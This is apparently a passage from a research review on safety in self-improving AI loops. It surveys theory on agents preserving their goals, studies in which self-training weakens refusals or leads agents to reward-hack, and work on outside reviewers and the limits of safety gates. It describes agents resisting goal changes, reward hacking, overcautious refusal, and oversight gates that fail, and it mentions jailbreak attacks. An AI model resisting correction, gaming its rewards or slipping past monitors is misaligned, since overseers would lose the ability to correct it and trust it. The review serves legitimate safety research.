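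Any one common behaviour is therefore likely to survive, but a long list of them is less likely to survive intact. If an agent's safety depends on 100 independent behaviours, each starting at 99%, the probability that all of them survive is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Larger samples slow the process. At 1,000 samples per cycle, a behaviour that starts at 99% takes about 110 cycles on average to reach 0% or 100%, and at a million samples it takes about 110,000.

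Real loops favour outputs with high scores rather than copying themselves at random. Suppose an unsafe shortcut starts in 1% of outputs, and the scoring makes the loop 10% more likely to keep it than the safe alternative. Ignoring chance, the shortcut's odds grow by a factor of 1.1 per cycle, and it overtakes the safe behaviour in cycle 49. If the scoring favours the safe behaviour by the same margin, the shortcut falls to about 1 in 10,000 outputs by then. In a loop that trains on large samples, a small bias in the score changes behaviour far more than sampling error does, so the trilemma is wrong about the main danger.

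### Why an agent might protect its own goals

So far, training has changed the agent from outside. An agent that chooses its own changes might have a reason to keep its values. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. By this argument, an agent that wants to cure a disease would refuse a change that made it want to collect stamps instead, because it would then stop working on the cure.

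Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem and found where it fails. In their model, each action can also change the agent's policy or its utility function, the formula that says how good an outcome is. Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Result |
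|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either its current policy or the changed one | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | Its current policy | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goal | The policy it will have after the change | Keeps its goal |

In simplified notation, a realistic agent gives an action $a$ the value

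$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}_{u_{\text{now}}}(h')\big].$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after the action and its result, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. The second term is the value of everything that follows if the agent acts on $\pi_{\text{next}}$, the policy that action $a$ leaves in place. The agent judges all of this by its present utility function, $u_{\text{now}}$.

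Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes the change and no longer needs to play well. A realistic agent refuses because its current goal is to win, and its future self would stop trying to.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal for that goal in the situations it actually encounters. Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result by requiring that the agent modify itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed this requirement and showed that even changes the agent makes when it is indifferent are essentially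 harmless.

The theorem assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows which of its actions will change it and how. It also covers only the utility function. The chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won, which would leave its goal intact but give it false information. In a self-scoring loop, such tampering is close to reward hacking.

Most loops that researchers have built differ from this model in a more basic way. In VisPlay, the optimiser changes the agent according to its scores, and the agent doesn't decide whether to accept the change. The collapse of voting loops looks more like the hedonistic case, since the model ended up in a state where the score was always high. Omohundro's argument becomes more relevant as agents start to choose their own training data, rewrite their own code or design their successors, because they can then act on a preference about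 what they become.

Even then, preserving a goal helps only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues assume that the original utility function captures what people want, and note that if it doesn't, the agent will resist attempts to change it. A similar problem arises for an agent that people designed to learn their values gradually. If it judges every change by its present, incomplete understanding of those values, it has a reason to switch off the learning, since further learning would lead it to pursue something else. A realistic agent may also stop exploring, because exploration usually serves its current goal less well. Goal preservation would therefore keep the agent's values from improving as well as from drifting.

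### Proving that a change is an improvement

An agent can have good reasons to keep its goal and still misjudge what a change will do. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design that avoids such mistakes by changing itself only when it has a proof. The machine starts with a program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and stops when it has proved

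$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now})>u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The machine then runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite the search might find later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proves this on the assumption that the machine's axioms are consistent.

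The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is useful according to the current one, a requirement that serves to preserve its goals. Whether this preserves human values depends on what the axioms contain. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. The machine could quickly prove that it should abandon its lengthy preparations and start pressing. If its designers had hoped for something better, it could not discover this by proof. Human values are much harder to write as axioms than the workings of a processor, and an error in them would carry into every proof.

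The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, and some true statements have no proof in any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic. This creates a particular difficulty when the machine wants to build a successor that relies on proofs as well. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a logical system $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it would like to reason as follows:

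1. The successor will act only if it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The second step is the problem because of Löb's theorem, which states that if $T$ can prove the sentence "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$ is true", then $T$ can already prove $X$. The agent could therefore trust a future proof that an action is safe only if it could already prove this itself, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. It could give the successor a weaker logical system that $T$ can prove reliable, but each generation would then reason with a weaker system than the last. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Because of it, the machine may be unable to prove that the most interesting rewrites are useful. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which shows that any rewrite the machine does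 prove useful is a good one.

The obstacle applies to agents that require certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*, sketching proofs that certain agents that follow updateless decision theory would not strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

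The first proof assumes that an agent's success depends only on its behaviour, so the world never rewards or punishes it for how it thinks. But the agent in this proof chooses all its future actions at once, so it never has to trust a later decision it can't predict. A second proof lets the agent make decisions one at a time, but has to assume that those decisions never fail to coordinate. In one example of such a failure, an agent must press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will press red, though it would have earned more by committing to green in advance. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent's trust in the second proof rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

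They also point out that a safety property rarely persists by itself. If an agent stays honest only because it reasons carefully, then its careful reasoning must also persist, along with whatever it depends on. An argument for long-term safety therefore has to cover most of the agent's design.

### What a closed system needs in order to learn

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, comes to a more hopeful conclusion about closed loops. He imagines an agent learning inside a sealed system while an observer outside judges its performance. The observer's verdict can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from an internal substitute such as a reward function. Schaul argues that it can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

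- Feedback: the internal scores carry enough information and stay aligned with the observer's judgement.
- Coverage: the agent keeps producing varied enough experience to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the system has enough computing power and memory.

His example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The agent works on a collection of theorems and conjectures, invents useful intermediate results, and earns a point for each new proof that a program verifies. It could get far beyond the mathematics it started with, because correct new proofs follow from the rules it already has. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs no further information about what the observer wants. This helps explain how a loop can become far more capable without learning anything more about human values.

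Wang and colleagues expect a loop to lose coverage as rare behaviours disappear from its data. Schaul also considers this a serious difficulty, but he thinks a wide range of tasks could help. He proposes having the agent play many "language games", in which players exchange text under fixed rules and receive a score at the end. Each game can be narrow enough to have a reliable score, and a higher-level critic chooses which games are worth playing. The critic can judge a game after seeing what the agent learns from it, which is easier than designing a perfect game in advance.

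Feedback is harder to get for values. An agent can use its scores to correct its behaviour but, as Schaul notes, this can't correct the scores themselves. He finds that none of the usual ways of training language models provides what a closed system needs. Predicting the next word gives a solid signal, but it only partly matches what people want. Human preferences match by definition, but collecting them opens the system. A reward model that stores those preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can exploit it, and it becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The higher-level critic has the same weakness, because something must keep its judgement aligned too.

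Schaul describes what a successful loop would need but doesn't show that anyone can build one whose feedback stays aligned. He also doesn't recommend relying on such a loop. He expects that developers of a real system would keep checking its alignment and would probably intervene during training.

### How much the starting system decides

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a plan in which AI systems take over the research on how to keep their successors aligned. He argues that if people start the process and then have no further involvement, the initial combination of self-improving AI and automated alignment researcher either is aligned with humanity or isn't. Automating the research can't make up for a misaligned initial combination, because the automated researcher is part of it.

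He allows one possible exception. If the system could faithfully simulate people and ask them what they think, their answers would arguably count as further human input. Such a simulation isn't possible today and may never be. A less faithful one would rely on the system's own learned model of people, which we would expect any attempt at an aligned system to include already.

A closed loop can't gain information about human values, so Conitzer's point fits the part of the trilemma that holds up. But the starting system needn't determine a single outcome. In the resampling example, two loops could start with the same 99% safe behaviour, and one could lose it by chance while the other kept it. If a loop's training involves any randomness, the starting system and its surroundings determine only the odds of staying aligned, and the developers would need to know those odds before they stopped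 supervising it.

Conitzer describes building an AI to do all later alignment research as "the last bit of alignment work we do". He doubts that we are close to knowing what situations such an AI would have to handle. Over the past two years, leading models have failed in new ways, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. People could respond to those failures because they were still involved.

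## What happened to safety in loops that have been run?

Researchers have tested several loops before and after they ran, and safety usually fell. The reason is less clear because most of these experiments compare a changed agent with an unchanged one, so they can't separate the effect of missing human supervision from the effect of further training of any kind.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the widest set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, and they looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the steps it follows to produce and check an answer).

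### Self-trained models

Shao and colleagues compared each published Absolute Zero model, which had learned by inventing and solving programming puzzles, with the model it started from. They tested the models on four sets of harmful requests. For the first three sets in the table, the score is the percentage of replies that a judge model rated safe. For RedCode-Gen, which contains requests for malicious software, it is the percentage of requests the model refused.

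| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

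All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops are small enough to be noise. HarmBench has 400 requests, so a drop of 4.5 points is only 18 replies. But SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 requests, so sampling error can't explain drops of 6 to 9 points there. The smaller coding model refused 50 of RedCode-Gen's 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

Shao and colleagues also ran the self-training themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing both models on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety trended downwards in both. They describe the loss as gradual, but they smoothed the curves, which would make even a sudden drop look gradual.

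No person supplied the tasks or marked the answers in this loop. Shao and colleagues looked through the puzzles and solutions and found ordinary programming work with nothing harmful in it, so the models didn't become less safe by copying bad examples.

These starting models were not very safe, but later work found a similar decline in models that were. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports 500 steps of Absolute Zero and another self-training method, EVOL-RL, on instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start. Their refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and ended at around 70–75%. The decline is therefore not limited to Qwen or to models that start out less safe. It also levelled off, at least within 500 steps, which doesn't fit the idea that safety in a closed loop must keep falling.

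Wang and colleagues, who proposed the trilemma, ran a loop that is closer to the isolated system in their proof. One Qwen3-8B agent wrote questions, another trained on them, and the first then trained on the second's results. People supplied no tasks or scores while the loop ran. Over 20 rounds, they attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a method called GCG that adds a string of characters tuned to make a model comply. The average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods.

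The attack already worked well at the start, since 3.6 is well above the harmless score of 1. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's weak defences against a specialised attack became somewhat weaker. It didn't test whether an agent that behaved well under normal use would begin to misbehave. Wang and colleagues report no comparison run in which the agents trained on questions people had chosen.

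Shao and colleagues found a larger change in SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing. A generator gives it harder tasks as it improves, and the system learns from recent failures that it identifies itself. On 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. After training, the agent started the task when a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, a kind of request the original agent had refused.

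The results varied a lot by type of risk. Unsafe completions involving phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while those involving reCAPTCHA tests, which are meant to keep bots out, fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each type had only about 14 tasks on average, and the percentages imply that the tests before and after training didn't always count the same number of tasks. The overall rise is therefore more reliable than the change for any one type.

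### Memory

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its model. SE-Agent, a different system from SEAgent, writes down lessons from past programming tasks and reads them before starting new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model. They then gave it the RedCode-Gen requests. With its new lessons, it refused 54.4% of them, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted.

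This is the most dramatic result in the study, but it is weak evidence about the effects of missing supervision. People had selected the problems, and the benchmark comes with tests that show whether a fix works. The agent supplied only the lessons. The prompt also changed from one that only called the model a helpful coding assistant to one that also told it to learn from strategies that had succeeded in earlier engineering tasks. A prompt full of successful coding strategies might weaken refusals whoever wrote it, and Shao and colleagues didn't test the agent with lessons written by people.

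A second experiment involved a customer service agent that remembered which actions had earned high ratings. In one example, a customer asks about the exchange policy, and the agent issues a refund. In a 100-round simulation, the agent's behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds please customers. Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment.

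In the refund simulation, a model supplied both the customers' requests and the ratings. However, the rating prompt in the study's appendix tells the simulated customer to give high marks only if the agent lies about a product. That prompt describes the sale of a drone, so the refund simulation may have used a different version. If it used this one, the agent was learning from a scorer that people had designed to reward dishonesty, and its decline would be much less surprising.

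Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which a bad action had earned good ratings, and tested whether leading models would repeat it. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the histories, no model made any of these mistakes. Some models resisted when the stakes were high. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the bad example in all ten customer service cases but in none of the ten financial ones. In one of the financial cases, it refused to advise someone on stealing from their grandmother's retirement account.

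Safety also declined over the 20 rounds of Wang and colleagues' memory-based loop, in which agents discussed topics with one another and stored summaries. The agents' resistance to attack fell more slowly than in the self-training loop, but their truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents were passing on one another's errors. This is plausible because nothing in the loop checked the summaries against outside facts.

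The kind of experience agents learn from also affects their safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety fell over runs of up to 800 steps, even when agents learned only from harmless experience, and identifies records of carrying out tasks as a main cause. Adding experience of refusing reduced unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too often.

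*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to trace failures to particular changes an agent made to itself. It simulates a workspace for a personal assistant, with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data about a fictional person. The agent first does a series of ordinary tasks and can rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools as it goes. It is then tested on new tasks that can be completed safely, and so is a copy that never changed itself. In one example, an agent adopts a rule that helped with an earlier task, then applies it where it doesn't belong and discloses access information that the recipient didn't need.

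Das and colleagues found such failures with all three models they tested (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) and for every kind of self-change. The researchers supplied the starting tasks, and a pipeline of models refined them. The agent got feedback from a judge model on how well it had completed the tasks, but none on safety. The pipeline searched for tasks on which the changed agent failed and the unchanged one stayed safe, so it is good at finding real failures but can't show how common they are. It would also miss cases where self-improvement made an agent safer.

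### Tools and workflows

AFlow, a program that tries different workflows and keeps those that perform best, had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, so people had again supplied both the tasks and the way to check the answers. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

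The winning workflow looks harmless: it generates three answers and picks one. But the step that picks tends to favour the more detailed answer. In one case it chose code that really contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message pretending to. A rough calculation suggests that this preference could account for most of the drop in refusals. If each of three independent attempts had a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the workflow picked a refusal only when all three refused, the refusal rate would be

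$$0.363^3\approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues observed. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match is partly luck. Still, the workflow could have become much less safe without the model becoming any more willing to help attackers.

In tests of tool use, Shao and colleagues had eight leading models create a tool for an ordinary task and then use it in a riskier setting, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. They also gave six models 371 copies of popular software projects with malicious code hidden inside, and the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them. The results show that agents are careless with code, which is a serious weakness, but they don't show that self-improvement caused it, because the tests had no earlier, safer version of the agent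 for comparison.

### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues also collected posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one thread, agents developed a made-up religion called Crustafarianism. In another, some agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. Wang and colleagues treat the site as a closed society, but people could prompt the agents and post there themselves, so we can't tell from a post alone where an idea came from.

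One example from Wang and colleagues begins with a user urging AIs to go on strike and overthrow humanity. The agent that replied kept repeating an off-topic compliment about "insightful architecture", which looks more like a sign of a badly made bot than of lost values. In another thread, an agent published what appeared to be the key to a paid AI service. Other agents joked along but also warned against using the key and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues call this a collusion attack, although the advice was sound.

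These cases are best read as anecdotes, because Wang and colleagues didn't count how often agents behaved well and have no measurements of the agents from before they joined the site.

### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of decline, and none restored the original level of safety:

| What changed | Remedy | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
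| Model (Absolute Zero, 7 billion base): safe replies on HarmBench | Further training on 1,000 safety examples | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent): refusals | Instruction to treat memories only as references | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow): refusals | Instruction not to pick unsafe answers | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered about 70% of the loss, while the two instructions recovered about a quarter. But the loss from self-training was small in this case, and the recovery amounts to 13 replies out of 400. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, the extra training also brought human judgements back into the process, so a loop that relied on it regularly would no longer be self-sustaining.

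SE-Agent solved 60% of the 50 programming problems with or without the instruction about memories. In the 40 cases with misleading histories, similar wording reduced unsafe choices from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. An explicit warning worked better against hidden malicious code, raising Qwen3-235B's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%. But someone has to know in advance what to warn about. The AFlow remedy was possible only because people had already studied the finished workflow and found the step causing the trouble.

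### Do the tests measure alignment?

Some of these scores can fall because an agent has become more capable. On HEx-PHI, Shao and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if the judge gave it the worst of five scores, reserved for replies that carry out the harmful request in full. A clumsy attempt to help with a harmful request could therefore count as safe. If self-training made the model better at following instructions, its safety score would drop even if it were no more willing to cause harm.

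SEAgent raises the same difficulty because it can't complete an unsafe task that is beyond its abilities. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5% with training. Shao and colleagues also measured whether it intended to act unsafely, and this got worse for most types of risk, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation. Greater skill also can't explain the fall in refusals in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, because declining a request takes little skill.

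Refusing harmful requests is also only a small part of following human intent. An agent could keep refusing to write malware while learning to cheat on its tests or mislead its users, and its refusal score wouldn't change. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score even though it would be useless. The refund and SEABench cases test intent more directly, because the agent has to work out what people would want when nobody has asked for anything obviously wrong.

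None of these studies reports a loop whose overall safety held steady without intervention. But most of them were designed to find failures, and stable safety scores are less likely to be published, so the published studies probably make decline look more common than it is.

### Was the lack of supervision to blame?

Ordinary training can also make a model less safe. Qi and others, cited by Shao and colleagues, found that refusals can weaken when developers train a model on entirely harmless data. This may be because a model's safety depends on a narrow set of directions in its weights, which further training easily disturbs, according to research described in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If so, a model trained in a loop might lose its refusals for the same reason as one that a company trains on its own documents.

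One of Shao and colleagues' tests supports this. They collected the puzzles that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had solved correctly during self-play, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the solutions. The copy set no goals and earned no rewards, yet its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, while self-play had lowered the score only to 63.5%. They suggest that pressure to perform well at the task may be a main cause. The result is also evidence against self-reward as the specific cause, since the model lost more safety without it. It doesn't settle the question, because the imitation data still came from a loop, and the two kinds of training may have changed the model by different amounts.

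None of the studies above compared safety against a model that got the same amount of training on tasks and rewards supplied by people. Jiang makes a similar point about ability, arguing that only comparisons with equal budgets can show whether a gain comes from self-evolution.

For Absolute Zero, the experiment could start with copies of the same instruction-tuned model. One would train on programming puzzles it invented. Another would train for just as long on programming problems written by people, with rewards based on people's answers. If both stopped refusing harmful requests at the same rate, the cause would be narrow training on programming, and self-generated tasks and rewards would add no further harm. If the self-taught copy refused less often than the other, the self-generated tasks and rewards would themselves be harmful.

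The third copy is needed because human-written programming problems contain no more information about weapons or fraud than the puzzles an agent writes for itself. It would train on the human-written problems mixed with some harmful requests and people's judgements of the replies. If only this copy stayed safe, human supervision would need to cover harmful requests as well as programming.

A rough version of the first comparison would take fairly little work. Zhao and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with models trained on problems selected by people, and running the same safety tests on those models would give an early indication. It would be less reliable than a new experiment because the models' training also differed from Absolute Zero's in length and method.

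## How much outside checking does a loop need?

In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct experiment on this question, reviewing about a third of a loop's work brought nearly all the benefit of reviewing everything. The reviewer was an outside language model that commented on the agents' work during training in two self-training loops, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. A gate gives firmer control than comments because it accepts or rejects each change before the change takes effect. In theory, however, a gate that can make mistakes may have to reject nearly everything to keep the total risk small over a long run.

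### An outside reviewer

The reviewer in ANCHOR is a separate 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It looks at five phases of the agent's work: the task it sets, its plan, its reasoning, its answer, and the results of running the code. The reviewer may point out an error or a risk but must not supply the correct answer. After each batch of tasks, a language model summarises the comments and adds the summary to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the agent reads before every task.

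In one review from the first training step, the agent's plan described the same function as returning its input in one place and as reversing a list of numbers and adding them up in another. The reviewer pointed out the contradiction and told the agent to plan again.

This reviewer is outside the loop but isn't human. It can pass on judgements that the agent lacks, because people trained it and wrote its instructions. But it gets no new information about what people want while the loop runs, so the agent and reviewer together are still isolated in Wang and colleagues' sense.

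The table compares six Qwen models before training, after the loop alone, after the loop with a fixed prompt of safety rules, and after the loop with ANCHOR. Each percentage is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three test sets, so lower is better. Each number in parentheses is how many of 41 misleading histories the model resisted, so higher is better. Bad actions had earned good ratings in these histories, as in those Shao and colleagues wrote.

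| Model and loop | Before | Loop alone | With fixed prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6% (22) | 24.1% (24) | 23.5% (23) | 22.5% (24) |
| General 7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9% (23) | 19.7% (15) | 19.6% (17) | 19.1% (19) |
| Coder 7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2% (24) | 21.1% (22) | 19.7% (24) | 16.2% (25) |
| Coder 14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7% (30) | 15.6% (27) | 15.0% (28) | 13.9% (29) |
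| Base 4B, R-Zero | 20.1% (23) | 16.0% (12) | 14.1% (16) | 10.0% (22) |
| Base 8B, R-Zero | 19.2% (25) | 12.8% (14) | 11.2% (18) | 7.9% (30) |

In all six cases, fewer attacks succeeded with ANCHOR than with the loop alone. The fixed prompt achieved a little under a third of the reduction, which suggests that most of the benefit came from comments on what the agent was doing. Average coding and mathematics scores stayed within two points of the loop's usual results.

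But safety didn't always return to its starting level. Attacks still succeeded against the smallest model 22.5% of the time, up from 15.6% before training, and three of the six models resisted fewer misleading histories than at the start.

R-Zero alone made both of its models better at withstanding attacks but much worse at resisting bad examples. Someone who tested only how well the models withstood attacks would have concluded that the loop was making them safer.

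The reviewer had instructions to look for unnecessary freebies and excessive apologies, which are close to the mistake that the customer service histories test for. This hint could have inflated the results, but those histories account for only 2 of the 16 extra cases that ANCHOR helped the 8-billion-parameter model resist, so the hint probably explains little of the gain.

### How often the reviewer has to look

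Shi and colleagues also varied the chance that the reviewer checks each phase of the work, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the two models they tested, a chance of 0.3 to 0.4 gave nearly the full benefit. They measured this benefit as an average of five scores, two of them for coding and mathematics, so safety alone might need more frequent review.

A training step covers a whole batch of tasks, so a reviewer that looks at a third of the work will still comment on almost every step. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how long a loop could safely run without review.

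Reviewing a sample works well here because the reviewer's summaries concentrate on recurring faults. If a fault appears in 10% of a batch of 60 tasks, reviewing a third of the batch would turn up two examples on average. But if a fault appears only once in 10,000 tasks and does serious damage, the same reviewer would miss it two times out of three.

The reviewer's usefulness also depends on what it checks. Removing its feedback on the execution results worsened the five scores by an average of 14.3%, compared with 1.7% for removing its comments on the final answers. The execution feedback was the most useful part of the review and one of the easiest to produce, since it consists of simple statistics on how many answers passed.

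A stronger reviewer improved 18 of 20 scores, mostly by modest amounts. ANCHOR added at most 16% to the time per training step in the five models for which Shi and colleagues report this figure. The reviewer also took up four of the eight graphics processors on the main server.

### The limits of a gate that can make mistakes

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates that decide whether a newly trained version of an agent should take effect, which ANCHOR never does. Scrivens works out how many good changes these gates can let through while keeping the total risk small.

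Suppose the loop proposes one change to itself at each step $n$. The gate measures some features of the change and uses them to guess whether it is safe. Scrivens calls this kind of gate a classifier, and describes it by two rates:

- The false acceptance rate, $\delta_n$, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe.
- The true positive rate, $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, is the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is safe.

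A good gate should meet two demands:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty.$$

The first demand limits the total risk. A gate that always accepts one unsafe change in a thousand fails this demand, because it could accept a thousand unsafe changes over a million steps. The second demand rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting every change.

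To see why these demands conflict, let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the measured features among safe and unsafe changes. If $A_n$ is the set of features that the gate accepts, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n=P^+(A_n)$ and $\delta_n=P^-(A_n)$. Scrivens assumes that the distributions overlap, so that unsafe changes can have any features that safe changes have. Let $\ell(x)$ be how many times more common the features $x$ are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Then

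$$\mathrm{TPR}_n=\int_{A_n}\ell\,dP^-.$$

Hölder's inequality limits the integral of a product of two functions. For any $\alpha>1$,

$$\int fg\,dP^-\le\Big(\int f^{\alpha}\,dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big(\int g^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\,dP^-\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha},$$

as long as $f$ and $g$ are never negative. Take $f=\ell$, and let $g$ be 1 for features that the gate accepts and 0 for all others. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so the last integral is simply $\delta_n$. This gives

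$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad C=\Big(\int \ell^{\alpha}\,dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \beta=1-\frac1\alpha.$$

The constant $C$ depends on how much safe and unsafe changes differ, and the argument holds only if $C$ is finite. If the two groups follow bell curves centered one standard deviation apart, choosing $\alpha=3$ gives $C\approx2.72$ and $\beta=2/3$. A gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million can then accept at most about one safe change in 3,700.

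Now suppose the gate gets stricter over time, with $\delta_n=1/n^2$. Its total risk is finite, but so is the total number of safe changes it can accept:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n\le2.72\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{4/3}}\approx9.8.$$

Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, no matter how long the loop ran. The same argument works whenever $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ with $p>1$, because choosing $\alpha$ larger than $p/(p-1)$ makes $p\beta$ greater than 1, so the sum on the right is finite.

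The argument fails if the risk shrinks more slowly but still has a finite total, as with $\delta_n=1/(n\ln^2 n)$ from the second step onwards. Raising these terms to the power $\beta$ makes their sum infinite, so the bound no longer limits how many safe changes the gate can accept. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier could in principle meet both demands in such a case.

### A million proposed changes

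Real loops don't run forever, so the finite case matters more in practice. Suppose the loop makes $N$ proposals and the false acceptance rates may add up to at most $B$. The best gate accepts the changes whose features most favour safety, and spreads its risk evenly over the proposals. For bell curves $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, its true positive rates add up to

$$U=N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big),$$

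where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

With 1,000 proposals, a risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate may accept only one unsafe change in 1,000, so it must set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is 2.09 standard deviations above the average safe change. Only 1.83% of safe changes score that high, so the gate accepts about 18 safe changes.

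With a million proposals, the threshold rises to 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. Only 0.0087% of safe changes, about 87 in total, pass it. A thousand times as many proposals produce less than five times as many accepted changes.

These totals count the gains as if every proposal were safe and the risks as if every proposal were unsafe. If only 1% of the million proposals were unsafe, the gate could accept one in 10,000 unsafe changes and still let through only one on average. It could then accept about 3,200 safe changes. The stricter count makes sense if the agent might start proposing mostly unsafe changes, but otherwise it is too pessimistic.

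The result also depends heavily on how well the gate can tell safe changes from unsafe ones. Applying the formula to larger separations, again with a risk budget of 1, gives the following:

| Separation | Share misjudged with the threshold halfway | Accepted out of 1,000 | Accepted out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 18 | 87 |
| 2 | 16% | 138 | 2,900 |
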